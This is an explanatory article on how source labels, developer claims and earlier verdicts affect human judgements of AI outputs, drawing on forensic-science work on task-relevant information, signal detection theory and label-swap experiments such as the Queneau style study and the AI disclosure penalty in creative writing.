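# How Labels, Claims and Earlier Verdicts Affect Human Judgements of AI Outputs

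## When does background information bias a judgement of an AI output?

People who judge the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually know something besides the output, and that knowledge can make their judgement better or worse. They make these judgements in many settings. Reviewers mark answers right or wrong for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Developers pay raters to pick the better of two responses and then train models on the picks, called preference data. Physicians and other experts grade answers in their own fields, and ordinary readers decide what to make of a news item or picture labelled "AI-generated".

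Suppose a chatbot has answered a mathematics question and shown its working, and a reviewer must mark the answer right or wrong. The reviewer may know that a machine wrote the answer, know which model it was, and have read the developer's claim that the model reasons like a doctoral student. They may also know that an earlier reviewer or an automatic checker marked the answer wrong. All of this is context, which means anything the reviewer knows beyond the output and the task. A source label states who or what produced the output. A prior verdict is a judgement that the reviewer sees before giving their own. Context can't always be separated from the output. *Biased and Biasing* (2025), which deals with the justice system, points out that the biasing information is sometimes part of the evidence itself. Similarly, a chatbot's habits of phrasing can reveal its origin even after someone has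 removed its name.

### When a source label is good evidence

Reviewers often judge an AI output more accurately when they use information beyond its text. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, opens with a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who make equally surprising claims about rocks. Their listener gives the geologist's claim a probability of 90% and the boy's 10%. That is sensible because geologists are right about rocks more often than teenagers are. A model's name can be evidence about its output in the same way.

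Suppose a reviewer knows from earlier tests that model A gets 20% of its answers wrong and model B gets 5% wrong. The reviewer then finds a suspicious step in an answer's working. Such steps appear in 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, whichever model wrote them. Out of 1,000 answers from A, 80 of the 200 wrong answers and 80 of the 800 right ones contain a suspicious step, so an answer from A with such a step has a 50% chance of being wrong. Out of 1,000 answers from B, 20 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones contain one, so the chance is 20 in 115, or about 17%.

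The written step is the same in both cases. Someone deciding whether to rely on this particular answer should still use the label, because the right decision may well be different at 50% than at 17%.

The more the reviewer can check, the less the label matters. If the reviewer works through the proof and finds a flaw that is a thousand times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one, the probabilities of error become 99.6% for A and 98.1% for B, so the label hardly matters. This is what "screens off" means in the essay's title. A label can therefore affect the judgement most where checking is hardest, for instance when the reviewer is short of time or expertise.

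### Why the same reasoning spoils a measurement

Suppose the reviewer's job is now to find out how often each model errs, and that the earlier tests were misleading, so A and B both get 10% of their answers wrong. The reviewer still believes the error rates are 20% for A and 5% for B, reasons exactly as before, and writes down a probability of error for 1,000 answers from each model. The reviewer gives answers with a suspicious step a 50% probability of error if they come from A and 17% if they come from B. For answers without a suspicious step, the probabilities are 14% for A and 3% for B.

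| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate the reviewer assumes | 20% | 5% |
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Average probability of error the reviewer reports | 18.9% | 5.2% |
| Answers marked wrong, if the reviewer fails those at even odds or worse | 130 | 0 |

The two sets of answers are equally good, but the reviewer reports that A errs more than three times as often as B. This difference comes from the error rates the reviewer assumed. The distortion is greater when the reviewer only marks each answer right or wrong, because they then fail 130 of A's answers and none of B's.

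Correct assumptions would not have helped much. The review would report the right error rates, but these would largely be the rates the reviewer had assumed, and readers could not tell. A reviewer who did not know the models' names would give A and B the same average, which would remove the false difference between them. That average could still be too high or too low, because the reviewer has to start from some assumed error rate.

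Whether a reviewer should use a piece of background information depends on the question they have to answer. The model's name is evidence about whether a particular answer is wrong, but a reviewer who relies on it when measuring how often that model is wrong is assuming the result. Similarly, an "AI-generated" notice on a picture is close to decisive for someone who wants to know whether the picture records a real event, but it is irrelevant to whether the picture is well composed.

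Some context that could bias a reviewer's verdict is useful to readers of the finished evaluation, who must decide how far to trust it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) list what these readers should be told, including who the auditors were, what access they had to the system, and who chose and paid them. They scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the selection and payment of auditors, so readers were missing some of the context they needed.

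### Task-relevant and task-irrelevant information

The idea that relevance depends on the question has a precise form in forensic science. A fingerprint examiner compares a print from a crime scene with a suspect's print, often while knowing things about the suspect. According to *Biased and Biasing*, information about a criminal record appears in over 40% of formal requests for examination. The US National Commission on Forensic Science urged examiners to avoid such task-irrelevant information, and Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, sets out the Commission's distinction in probabilities. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the two prints come from the same finger, *E* the features that the examiner observes, and *C* a piece of context. Then *C* is task-relevant if

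*p(E | H, C) ≠ p(E | H)* or *p(E | not-H, C) ≠ p(E | not-H)*.

In words, the context must change how probable the observed features are, given that *H* is true or given that it is false. The fact that the print came from a curved surface passes this test, because curvature distorts prints. A confession may well make *H* more probable, but it fails the test because, if the suspect left the print, the two prints should look alike whether or not the suspect confessed.

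In the two-model example, *H* is "the answer is wrong" and *E* is the suspicious step. The step appears in 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones for both models, so knowing the model's name changes only the starting probability of error, not the two conditional probabilities. The name is therefore task-irrelevant by the Commission's test. It would be task-relevant if model B habitually skipped steps even in correct proofs, because a skipped step would then be weaker evidence of an error by B. Facts about how the output was produced can also be task-relevant. For example, a missing conclusion is weaker evidence of bad reasoning if the chatbot hit a length limit.

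A slightly wider definition of task-relevant information is more useful for reviews of AI outputs. On this definition, information is task-relevant if the reviewer needs it to answer the question they were given. The Commission's formula covers the special case in which the question is what the evidence shows by itself. Under the wider definition, bias is the influence of task-irrelevant information on the judgement. This is close to the word's usual meaning in forensic methodology, as Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) describe it in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*. *Justice at Risk?* (2025) similarly describes bias as information having an "unjustified impact" on a decision and possibly leading to an incorrect one. On either definition, a biased judgement can still be correct. A label effect is a change in the judgement of the same output when only its source label changes.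 Whether it is a bias therefore depends on what the reviewer had to find out.

Curley, Munro and colleagues dispute that the line is this clear. In a *Reply* to critics of their review of the forensic literature, they object that the Commission's text shifts between the probability of the evidence and conclusions about the hypothesis. They also argue that an examiner who ignores prior probabilities commits base-rate neglect, a well-known error of judgement. They add that context can help catch errors, since a result that looks very unlikely given the rest of the case may lead an examiner to discover a mix-up in the samples.

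The base-rate objection is strong when the reviewer makes the final decision, but much weaker when someone else does, because that person can apply the base rate later. The reviewer can report that the suspicious step is four times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one, and the decision-maker can combine that with the 20% or 5% base rate. Checking for mix-ups does require context, but someone other than the reviewer could do it.

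Trained people also disagree about what is relevant. *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?* (Gardner, Kelley and colleagues, 2019) found no consensus among analysts. Curley and colleagues cite figures from that work showing that 6–10% of analysts would look at a suspect's criminal history and about 20–30% at a confession. The Commission's test excludes both. Raters told only to pick the better response have even less guidance, so they will probably disagree at least as much.

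### Three kinds of harm

Irrelevant context seems to move experts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Some of those changes were probably ordinary inconsistency, since Thompson cites a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time. Curley and colleagues add that many experiments in this field lack a control group or an adequate sample, and that several found no significant effect on accuracy. A count of changed verdicts also does not show how context affected the judgements. Context can shift the average score, make reviewers worse at telling good from bad, or make their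 verdicts depend on one another, and any of these can happen without the others.

The simplest kind of bias is a shift in the average score. Suppose a reviewer without context judges 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, and passes 80 of the good and 20 of the bad. A very positive description from the developer might make the same reviewer more lenient, so that 91 good answers and 37 bad ones pass. The overall pass rate rises from 50% to 64%. Under the standard signal detection model, the reviewer distinguishes good answers from bad as well as before, but applies a lower standard for passing.

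If judges were equally lenient towards every model, the models' ranking might stay the same, but a pass would be weaker evidence that an answer was good. Before judges saw the description, a good answer was four times as likely to pass as a bad one; afterwards it is about two and a half times as likely. This loss can be steep. Thompson fitted a statistical model to the results of a large study of fingerprint examiners. At the threshold the examiners used, an identification was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers. Lowering the threshold by about a quarter of a standard deviation halves that figure, and lowering it by about one standard deviation reduces it to 39.

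A looser threshold can still be the better policy for decisions. Thompson put his examiners into a simplified legal system where a false conviction counted as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. The loosest threshold he tried gave the best overall outcome when 90% of suspects were guilty, and the strictest did when 10% were guilty. However, 8.1% of innocent suspects were convicted under the loosest threshold, compared with 0.6% under the strictest. He also doubts that examiners could adjust their thresholds well, because what they know of the case comes from police and prosecutors and may be slanted. A reviewer whose idea of a model's reliability comes from its developer has much the same problem.

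A reduced ability to tell good answers from bad ones is harder to detect. A reviewer who trusts a well-known name may read less closely, miss errors in weak answers and fail some strong ones for superficial reasons. If 65 of the 100 good answers and 35 of the 100 bad ones now pass, the overall pass rate is still 50%, so anyone who compared only the averages would conclude that the context had no effect.

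The effect of lost independence appears only when someone combines several judgements. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three follow the same earlier verdict, which is right 80% of the time, their majority is also right 80% of the time, so the second and third reviewers add nothing. They also agree perfectly, which many readers would take as a sign of quality. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* describes research that found a similar pattern in eyewitnesses, who often changed their lineup choice to match after hearing that a suspect had confessed.

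This harm can occur even when the background information makes the examiner more accurate. DNA analysis is more reliable than fingerprint comparison, so a fingerprint examiner who knows the DNA result will tend to be right more often. But the court then hears the DNA evidence twice, once directly and once through the fingerprint verdict. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, called this the criminalist's paradox, in which analysts who use context to be right more often can make the court less likely to get the case right. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, discuss the principle that anyone making an inference should use all the relevant evidence available. They argue that it applies to the judge, who has to weigh everything, but not to the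 examiner, whose result is one input among several. They concede that nobody has tested the postulated harm on real verdicts, and that such a study may be impossible.

Gebharter and Sikorski consider a fingerprint examiner who leans slightly towards a match, learns that the DNA test found none, and reports "no match". The court then sees two results that agree. If it had seen them conflict, it might have asked for more tests. If the suspect was guilty, the examiner's caution has helped to free them.

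Gebharter and Sikorski's remedy goes beyond the Commission's test, because even task-relevant facts can be counted twice. An examiner may allow for contamination of a DNA sample, and the court may then discount the result for the same contamination. In a review of AI outputs, a rater might score answers leniently if they hit a length limit, and an analyst might later correct the scores for the same limit. When decision-makers treat the expert's verdict and the extra information as separate evidence, Gebharter and Sikorski propose that the expert use only extra information the decision-maker does not have. Decision-makers who understand how the verdict and the information are related can avoid counting contamination twice, so they would rather have the expert take it into account.

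## How is the effect of context measured?

Researchers measure the effect of a label by changing the label reviewers see while keeping the output the same. Comparing the scores of AI-written and human-written texts does not isolate this effect, because the texts themselves also differ. Other kinds of context have to be tested in the same way. To measure the effect of a developer's claim on ratings, for example, an experimenter has to show some reviewers the output with the claim and others the same output without it.

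### Labelled against unlabelled outputs

In the simplest experiment, one group of reviewers sees outputs with true source labels, and another group sees the same outputs without labels. If AI-written answers score 4.0 without a label and 3.7 with one, the label lowers their score by 0.3 points. That difference may be all a website's owners need to know to decide whether to label its AI-written text.

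The experiment does not show why the score fell. Reviewers may think less of AI, or they may read any text more critically once they know something about where it came from. The experiment also can't show whether a human-written answer would lose the same 0.3 points under an "AI-generated" label, because no human-written answer is given that label. The measured effect also depends partly on what reviewers assume when they see no label, since some will assume that a person wrote the text and others will suspect a machine.

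Studies that use true labels and have no unlabelled group are even harder to interpret. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment on whether people felt heard after receiving a reply from a human or an AI. People generally rated the AI replies as more supportive, but this advantage disappeared when they believed that an AI had written them. When the labels were accurate, both kinds of reply did equally well, probably because the AI replies were better written but lost support when people knew their source. From those equal scores alone, a reader might conclude that the replies were equally good.

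### Swapping the labels

A label-swap design adds a group of reviewers who see the labels reversed. The same text then appears under both labels, so any difference between the two groups must come from the labels or from chance. Haverals and Martin (2026) used this design in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, an experiment on literary style. They took 30 exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation of *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. For each exercise, they gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the plain version of the story that opens the book and a short instruction such as "Rewrite the story as a haiku."

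Haverals and Martin recruited 580 participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. They kept 556, after removing 22 who failed attention checks and two who ran out of time. For each of five styles, participants read a description of the style and the plain version of the story, then chose which of two passages better captured the style. Each participant stayed in one condition throughout.

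| Condition | Label on GPT-4's passage | Label on Queneau's passage | Judgements | GPT-4's passage chosen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | none | none | 930 | 55.3% (52.1–58.5) |
| True labels | AI-generated | human-written | 925 | 47.8% (44.6–51.0) |
| Swapped labels | human-written | AI-generated | 925 | 61.5% (58.4–64.6) |

The label effect is the difference between the last two rows, 61.5 − 47.8 = 13.7 percentage points. The passages themselves cannot explain it, because their text was the same whichever label they carried. This applies, for instance, to GPT-4's vocabulary, which was more varied than Queneau's in 26 of the 30 pairs and may have appealed to some readers.

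Haverals and Martin also express the difference as Cohen's *h*, a measure of effect size for two percentages. Percentages near 0 or 100 vary less by chance than percentages near 50, so a four-point rise from 1% is easier to detect than a four-point rise from 50%. Cohen's *h* allows for this by transforming each proportion *p* before subtracting:

*h* = 2 arcsin √0.615 − 2 arcsin √0.478 = 1.803 − 1.527 ≈ 0.28

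By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

The 13.7-point difference between true and swapped labels can be divided using the blind condition. The figure for GPT-4's passages was 55.3% in the blind condition, 7.5 points lower with true labels (47.8%) and 6.2 points higher with swapped labels (61.5%). Each of these changes mixes a penalty for the AI label with a bonus for the human label, because participants saw two labelled passages and both labels changed together. When GPT-4's passage carried the AI label, the other passage carried the human one, and both labels would have pushed readers towards the other passage. If the labels affect both authors' passages alike, the two changes should be about equal in size, and the 1.3-point gap between them is well within what chance would produce.

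Studies that compare different conditions can report different effects even when their readers are equally biased. Here, a researcher who ran only the blind and true-label conditions would have reported an effect of 7.5 points, while one who ran only the two labelled conditions would have reported 13.7. Neither could have determined whether readers disliked the machine or admired the human.

### Crossing the true source with the label

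Separating a penalty from a bonus requires reviewers to judge one text at a time. In a full crossing, texts from each source appear under each label, and a further group sees them with no label. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used this design for relationship advice. They took 50 pieces by people and 50 by GPT-4, all written for a friend facing a breakup. Each participant rated five of them on a scale from 1 to 5 and received the same information about authorship for all five: that people had written them, that an AI had, or nothing at all. These were the average ratings for overall quality:

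| True author | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Each column holds the label constant, so the difference between its scores is the effect of the text. GPT-4's advice scored higher than human-written advice in all three columns. The effect of the label is the difference between scores in the same row, where the text is constant. Compared with no label, the AI label lowered the score of GPT-4's advice by 0.17 and the human label raised it by 0.05. For human-written advice, the AI label lowered the score by 0.08 and the human label raised it by 0.04.

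The table also shows whether the label affects the two kinds of text differently, which statisticians call an interaction. GPT-4's lead is 0.49 under the human label and 0.39 under the AI label, so the AI label seems to lower scores for GPT-4's advice slightly more than scores for human advice. But that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.36). The overall effect of the label also did not meet the significance threshold that Festor and colleagues had set in advance (*p* = 0.038, against a required 0.01). The true author made a much clearer difference, with GPT-4's advice averaging 4.02 and human advice 3.58.

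A full crossing has to include some unlikely combinations of text and label. Readers may not believe that a person wrote a text full of phrases typical of chatbots. Festor and colleagues used texts that earlier judges had rated as the most human-looking, which makes the false labels easier to believe but the sample less typical of AI advice.

Some researchers test only some of the combinations of author and label. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers assigned "human" or "AI" labels at random. This isolates the label's effect on judgements of AI-written replies, but doesn't show whether the effect would be as large for human-written ones.

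### Has the standard changed, or the ability to tell good from bad?

None of these averages shows whether a label makes people better or worse reviewers. Participants in the Queneau study spent 116 seconds on each judgement when they saw no labels and about 90 seconds when they saw them, so they may have relied on the labels in place of some of the reading. Judgements of literary style have no agreed correct answers, so Haverals and Martin could not check whether the quicker judgements were also worse.

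Where an answer key exists, signal detection theory can separate the two changes. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression that it is true, and that the reviewer accepts the item if this impression exceeds some threshold. True items leave stronger impressions on average than false ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative criterion means that the reviewer accepts items readily, and a positive one means that they need a stronger impression before accepting.

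Both come from two acceptance rates. Let *H* be the share of true items that a reviewer accepts and *F* the share of false ones, and let *z* turn a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.8) = 0.84. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Suppose reviewers see a set of statements, half of which are true. Without a label, they accept 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. With an "AI-generated" label, they accept 70% and 30%.

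| | True items accepted | False items accepted | *d′* | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| "AI-generated" label | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

The label made these reviewers stricter but barely changed their ability to tell true statements from false ones. Measuring only accuracy would miss the effect, because they are right 70% of the time in both conditions. Testing only true statements would make the label look harmful, because acceptance of those falls from 80% to 70%. By contrast, the careless reading described earlier lowered the pass rate for good answers from 80% to 65% and raised it for bad answers from 20% to 35%. This reduces *d′* from 1.68 to 0.77 and leaves the criterion at zero.

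Measuring a change in *d′* takes a lot of data. With 200 independent judgements of true statements and 200 of false ones in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the change in criterion would be about 0.18, so the shift of 0.29 would be clearly detectable. The margin on the change in *d′* would be about 0.37, a third of the original 1.09. A study of that size could therefore find no significant change in discrimination even if the label had reduced it substantially.

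When reviewers give ratings instead of accepting or rejecting, the effect of a label can be measured by how much it changes the gap between the ratings of good and bad items. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as a false dilemma or a slippery slope. Each person saw either the same label on every comment (human, AI, human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance) or no labels. On a five-point scale, the comments with fallacies averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 with the AI label and 3.35 with the human label. Comments without fallacies averaged 3.84 overall, with little difference between labels.

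The gap between sound comments and those with fallacies was therefore about 1.4 points without a label and only about 0.5 under the human label. Averaging all the ratings would have shown that the human label made readers more generous, but hidden that it made them worse at noticing bad reasoning. The unlabelled group's rating of the comments with fallacies was close to the AI-label group's, so most of the difference between the two labels came from the human label raising scores.

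### Reviewers and items as random factors

Haverals and Martin collected 2,780 judgements, but these are not all independent. Each participant made five, and a participant who likes playful writing may favour Queneau all five times. The judgements also cover only 30 pairs of passages. If one of GPT-4's passages is unusually good, everyone who sees it will tend to choose it.

Researchers usually deal with this by fitting a mixed-effects model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, give one for a design that crosses source with label. Their judges were language models, but the same equation works for people:

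score = *β*₀ + *β*_L · label + *β*_A · actual source + *β*_LA · (label × actual source) + reviewer + item + error

The *β* terms are fixed effects, the quantities the researcher wants to know. *β*_L is the effect of the label, *β*_A is the effect of who really produced the output, and *β*_LA is the interaction between them. The reviewer and item terms are random effects. The model treats the reviewers as a sample from a larger population, in which some mark more harshly than others, and estimates how much they vary. It does the same for the items. The result then applies to reviewers and items beyond those in the study, as long as the samples were reasonably representative.

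In Festor and colleagues' data, differences between raters accounted for 29% of the variation in quality ratings, and differences between texts accounted for another 19%. Their model therefore treats the roughly 3,000 ratings as far fewer than 3,000 independent observations. The test of the true author's effect has about as many independent units as there were texts (100), and the test of the label's effect has about as many as there were raters (641). Settling whether GPT-4 gives better advice than people do would have required more pieces of advice, and recruiting more raters would have helped little.

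Ignoring which judgements came from the same reviewer makes results look too precise. Haverals and Martin give a 95% interval for *h* of 0.19 to 0.37, which matches the result of treating every judgement as independent. If each participant's five judgements were correlated at 0.1, the interval would widen to about 0.17 to 0.38. The wider interval does not threaten their conclusion, and they found the effect just as clearly when they compared participants' averages instead of single judgements.

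Ignoring differences between items can do more damage. If a thousand readers judge one labelled poem, their answers can give a very precise estimate of the label's effect on that poem but almost no evidence about poems in general. The Queneau study is much better in this respect, since the label effect ran in the expected direction in 25 of the 30 styles. It provides weaker evidence about any one style. In the lipogram, a text that must avoid the letter "e", GPT-4 broke the rule nine times. Haverals and Martin note that readers chose its version less often when it carried the human label (6 of 33) than when it carried the AI label (12 of 31), and they infer that readers kept applying a rule they could check. That is possible, but only about 31 people judged each style in each condition. With groups that small, chance alone would give the 30 effects a standard deviation of about 12 percentage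 points, and the actual figure is 13, so the lipogram result may be due to chance.

A model with only the reviewer and item terms shown above assumes that the label adds or subtracts the same amount for every item. If the label's effect varies between items, this model will usually make the estimate of the average effect look more precise than it is. The model should then also include random slopes, which let the effect differ from item to item.

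### How many judgements are enough?

An experimenter who expects an effect like the one in the Queneau study can work out in advance how many judgements to collect. For a comparison of two conditions, the number in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *h*².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the study would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. With *h* = 0.28, *n* is about 200 independent judgements per condition. Comparing a single condition with a fixed value such as 50% would need only half as many, because a fixed value has no sampling error.

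Most studies collect several judgements from each reviewer. If each reviewer gives *m* judgements with a correlation of *ρ* between them, the total number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Five judgements correlated at 0.1 give a factor of 1.4, so the experimenter needs about 280 judgements per condition, or 56 reviewers. If the correlation were 0.29, the share of variation that Festor and colleagues found between raters, the experimenter would need about 430 judgements, or 86 reviewers. Choices between two passages probably have lower correlations than ratings, because a reviewer who marks everything generously still has to choose one of the two.

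The Queneau study had at least 925 judgements in each condition, easily enough for its main comparison. Its comparisons with the blind condition need more judgements because the effects are about half the size (*h* of 0.15 and 0.13), and halving an effect roughly quadruples the judgements required. Detecting these effects with 80% power would take about 700 and 1,000 independent judgements per condition, respectively, or nearly 1,000 and 1,400 at a correlation of 0.1. An experimenter comparing labelled with blind review should plan for the smaller effect.

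Exclusions can also leave a study smaller than planned. Festor and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 900 participants and recruited 931, but they analysed only 641. They found no clear label effect, but the same result from a sample of the planned size would have been stronger evidence against one.

### When the label does not do what the researcher intended

Participants who work out what a study is about may give the answers they think the researcher wants, or deliberately resist the label to show that they are fair. This is especially likely when the same people judge a text before and after learning its source. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers rated a text's author, then learned what percentage of the text an AI had generated or edited and saw those sentences highlighted. They then rated the author again and explained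 any changes. Comparing each reader's two ratings avoids the problem of differences between readers. But readers could probably tell what the researchers were interested in, and asking them to explain changes suggests that changes are expected. Other readers may stick to their first rating to look consistent.

Even without a before-and-after rating, people who see both labels may exaggerate the difference between them. A text labelled "AI-generated" may seem mechanical next to one labelled "human-written" but normal by itself. This contrast effect may help explain why studies that show both labels to the same people tend to report larger effects. Assigning each person to a single condition does not always prevent it. Haverals and Martin assigned each person to one of three conditions, but everyone in the two labelled conditions saw a human label and an AI label side by side in every comparison.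 Participants in the studies by Nahar and colleagues and by Festor and colleagues each saw only one label throughout, so they had much less reason to compare.

A blind condition can also reveal that the study is about AI. Haverals and Martin kept every mention of AI out of theirs, even leaving out the questions about participants' use of AI tools. But *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), a label-swap study with 16,200 judgements, asked its blind raters to guess which of two texts a human had written before asking which they preferred. The guesses are useful because raters sometimes recognise the source without a label. But raters who have just decided that one text is by a machine are no longer judging blind, even if they guessed wrong. Asking for the preference first would have avoided this problem.

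Some participants never notice the label or don't believe it. Suppose a label moves choices by 20 points among people who notice and believe it, and has no effect on anyone else. If 70% of participants notice and believe it, the average effect across the study will be 14 points. That is the right figure for predicting what happens when a website adds such a label, but it understates the effect of believing the label. Participants can also partly doubt a label. In the experiment with AI-written replies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, the more people suspected that an AI had edited a reply labelled as human, the less empathetic they found it. Suspicion may have lowered the ratings, or people may have suspected AI because they found a reply cold.

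A manipulation check tests whether participants took in the label, usually by asking them at the end what they were told. Excluding people who fail is risky because, if one group fails more often, the exclusions can undo the similarity that random assignment created. Festor and colleagues removed 288 people who could not recall their instructions, which left 268 in the AI-label group, 218 in the human-label group and 155 in the group with no label. If the groups began at about 310 each, the unlabelled group lost half its members and the AI-label group about one in seven, perhaps because it is harder to remember having been told nothing. Those who remained in the unlabelled group may have been unusually attentive.

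Nahar and colleagues took a safer approach by analysing everyone first, then repeating the analysis with only the people who had correctly identified their label. They found that the label still changed how people rated fallacies. Haverals and Martin used attention checks, which show that participants were reading the passages, but they report no test of whether participants remembered or believed the labels.

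A label may also convey more than the researcher intends. The labels in the Queneau study were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The first names a published author and a translator, which suggests that an editor thought the text worth publishing. Readers who preferred the text with this label may have been responding to prestige rather than to human authorship. Haverals and Martin found an effect of 13.4 points among the 382 participants who had never heard of the book, so admiration for *Exercises in Style* cannot be the main cause. They also found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only language models judged the texts in that version. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the 13.7-point effect among human readers would remain if the label named an unknown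 person instead of a published author.

Chae and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with models by using labels that named nobody. Each judge was told either that a piece of work was its own or that it came from "another language model". Experiments on people could similarly compare "written by a person" with "written by an AI", then add names and credentials in separate conditions to measure the effect of each.

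## Do reviewers mark down work labelled as made by AI?

People usually rate the same piece of work lower when they believe an AI made it. The average drop is small, but it varies a great deal with the kind of work and how researchers ask. This finding is about judgements of quality, such as how enjoyable a story is or how clear a summary is, not about whether people believe what a labelled text claims.

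### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set of experiments. Between March 2023 and June 2024, they ran 16 preregistered experiments, filing their plans before collecting data, with 27,491 participants in the final samples. Each participant read and rated one poem or short story, almost always by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written it and others that a person had. The supposed human author was "a poet" in the first experiment but only "a participant in a prior study" in the later ones, so a preference for the human author in those later experiments can't come from prestige, as it might have for Queneau.

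Readers rated creative writing 6.2% lower on average when it was labelled as AI-generated, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. *The authenticity penalty*, a trade-press article, gives the effect as a Cohen's *d* of 0.24 and reports that it was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. At 0.24, a random reader who believed a human wrote the text would rate it higher than a random reader who believed an AI wrote it about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. In one experiment, the average quality rating of third-person stories fell from 5.42 to 5.21 on a seven-point scale.

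None of the 16 experiments had a group that saw the work without a label, so they can't separate a penalty for AI from a bonus for a human author. Studies by Festor and colleagues and by Nahar and colleagues did include such groups, but their results differ on which effect is larger.

The penalty applies even when a person wrote the text. In their last experiment, Raj and colleagues used five human-written stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. Readers who thought an AI had written them rated their appeal 0.39 points lower than readers who thought a person had.

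Studies of short stories have not always found a penalty. *Art-ificial Intelligence*, a 2023 preprint by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reported that disclosing the use of AI made no meaningful difference to how people evaluated stories. Raj withdrew the preprint in June 2024, and the larger experiments with stories did find a penalty. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no author line. The labels did not shift average ratings, but that result is compatible with a penalty of 0.24 standard deviations. With about 85 people per condition, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of that size. It would have needed about 270 per condition to reach the usual 80%.

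### Attempts to remove the penalty

Most of the 16 experiments also tested whether something could change the size of the penalty. Raj and colleagues took many of their ideas from earlier research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice or decisions even when they are good.

| What the experimenters varied | Participants | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First- or third-person narration (two experiments) | 1,342 and 2,753 | Larger for first-person poems on enjoyment only; a similar but weaker result for stories |
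| Poetry or prose, and the emotional tone | 2,755 | No clear change |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters (two experiments) | 2,739 and 3,510 | Smaller for aliens in the first, but not in the second; larger for animals in the second only |
| Instructions to judge artistry, or objective quality and coherence | 3,590 | No clear change |
| An article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities, read beforehand | 1,526 | No clear change |
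| Factual or humanising details about the author, or a description of AI as a tool | 1,799 | No clear change |
| A fuller human persona for the AI (four experiments) | 864, 909, 908 and 1,280 | Larger in the first; no clear change in the other three |
| A person and an AI working together (three experiments) | 856, 665 and 1,572 | A penalty about as large as for AI alone |

The remaining experiment, with 423 people, tested whether the label gave readers mixed feelings. It did not; they simply liked the text less.

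The evidence that these attempts failed is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself. Testing whether an article reduces the penalty means comparing two differences, each with its own sampling error. The 1,526 people in that experiment were split into eight groups of about 190, so the 95% margin of error on any change in the penalty was about 0.28 standard deviations, which is larger than the average penalty. People who had just read the article on AI's emotional abilities still rated the AI-labelled story lower (*p* = 0.001), so the article didn't eliminate the penalty, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the article had halved it. The experiment on instructions was larger, with a margin of about 0.13, so it would very probably have detected the change if the penalty had disappeared completely, but it could easily have missed a halving.

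With so many comparisons, a few will also look significant by chance. The results for alien characters and for the human persona are probably due to chance, because they did not recur when the experimenters repeated the tests.

There is stronger evidence that readers also mark down work they believe a person made with AI. For the prize-winning stories, the penalty was 0.393 points when readers believed an AI was the sole author and 0.390 when they believed a person had used one. The size of the penalty may still depend on the kind of help. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), researchers told readers how much and what type of AI assistance a writer had used. Ratings of essays and stories fell most clearly when the AI had generated new content.

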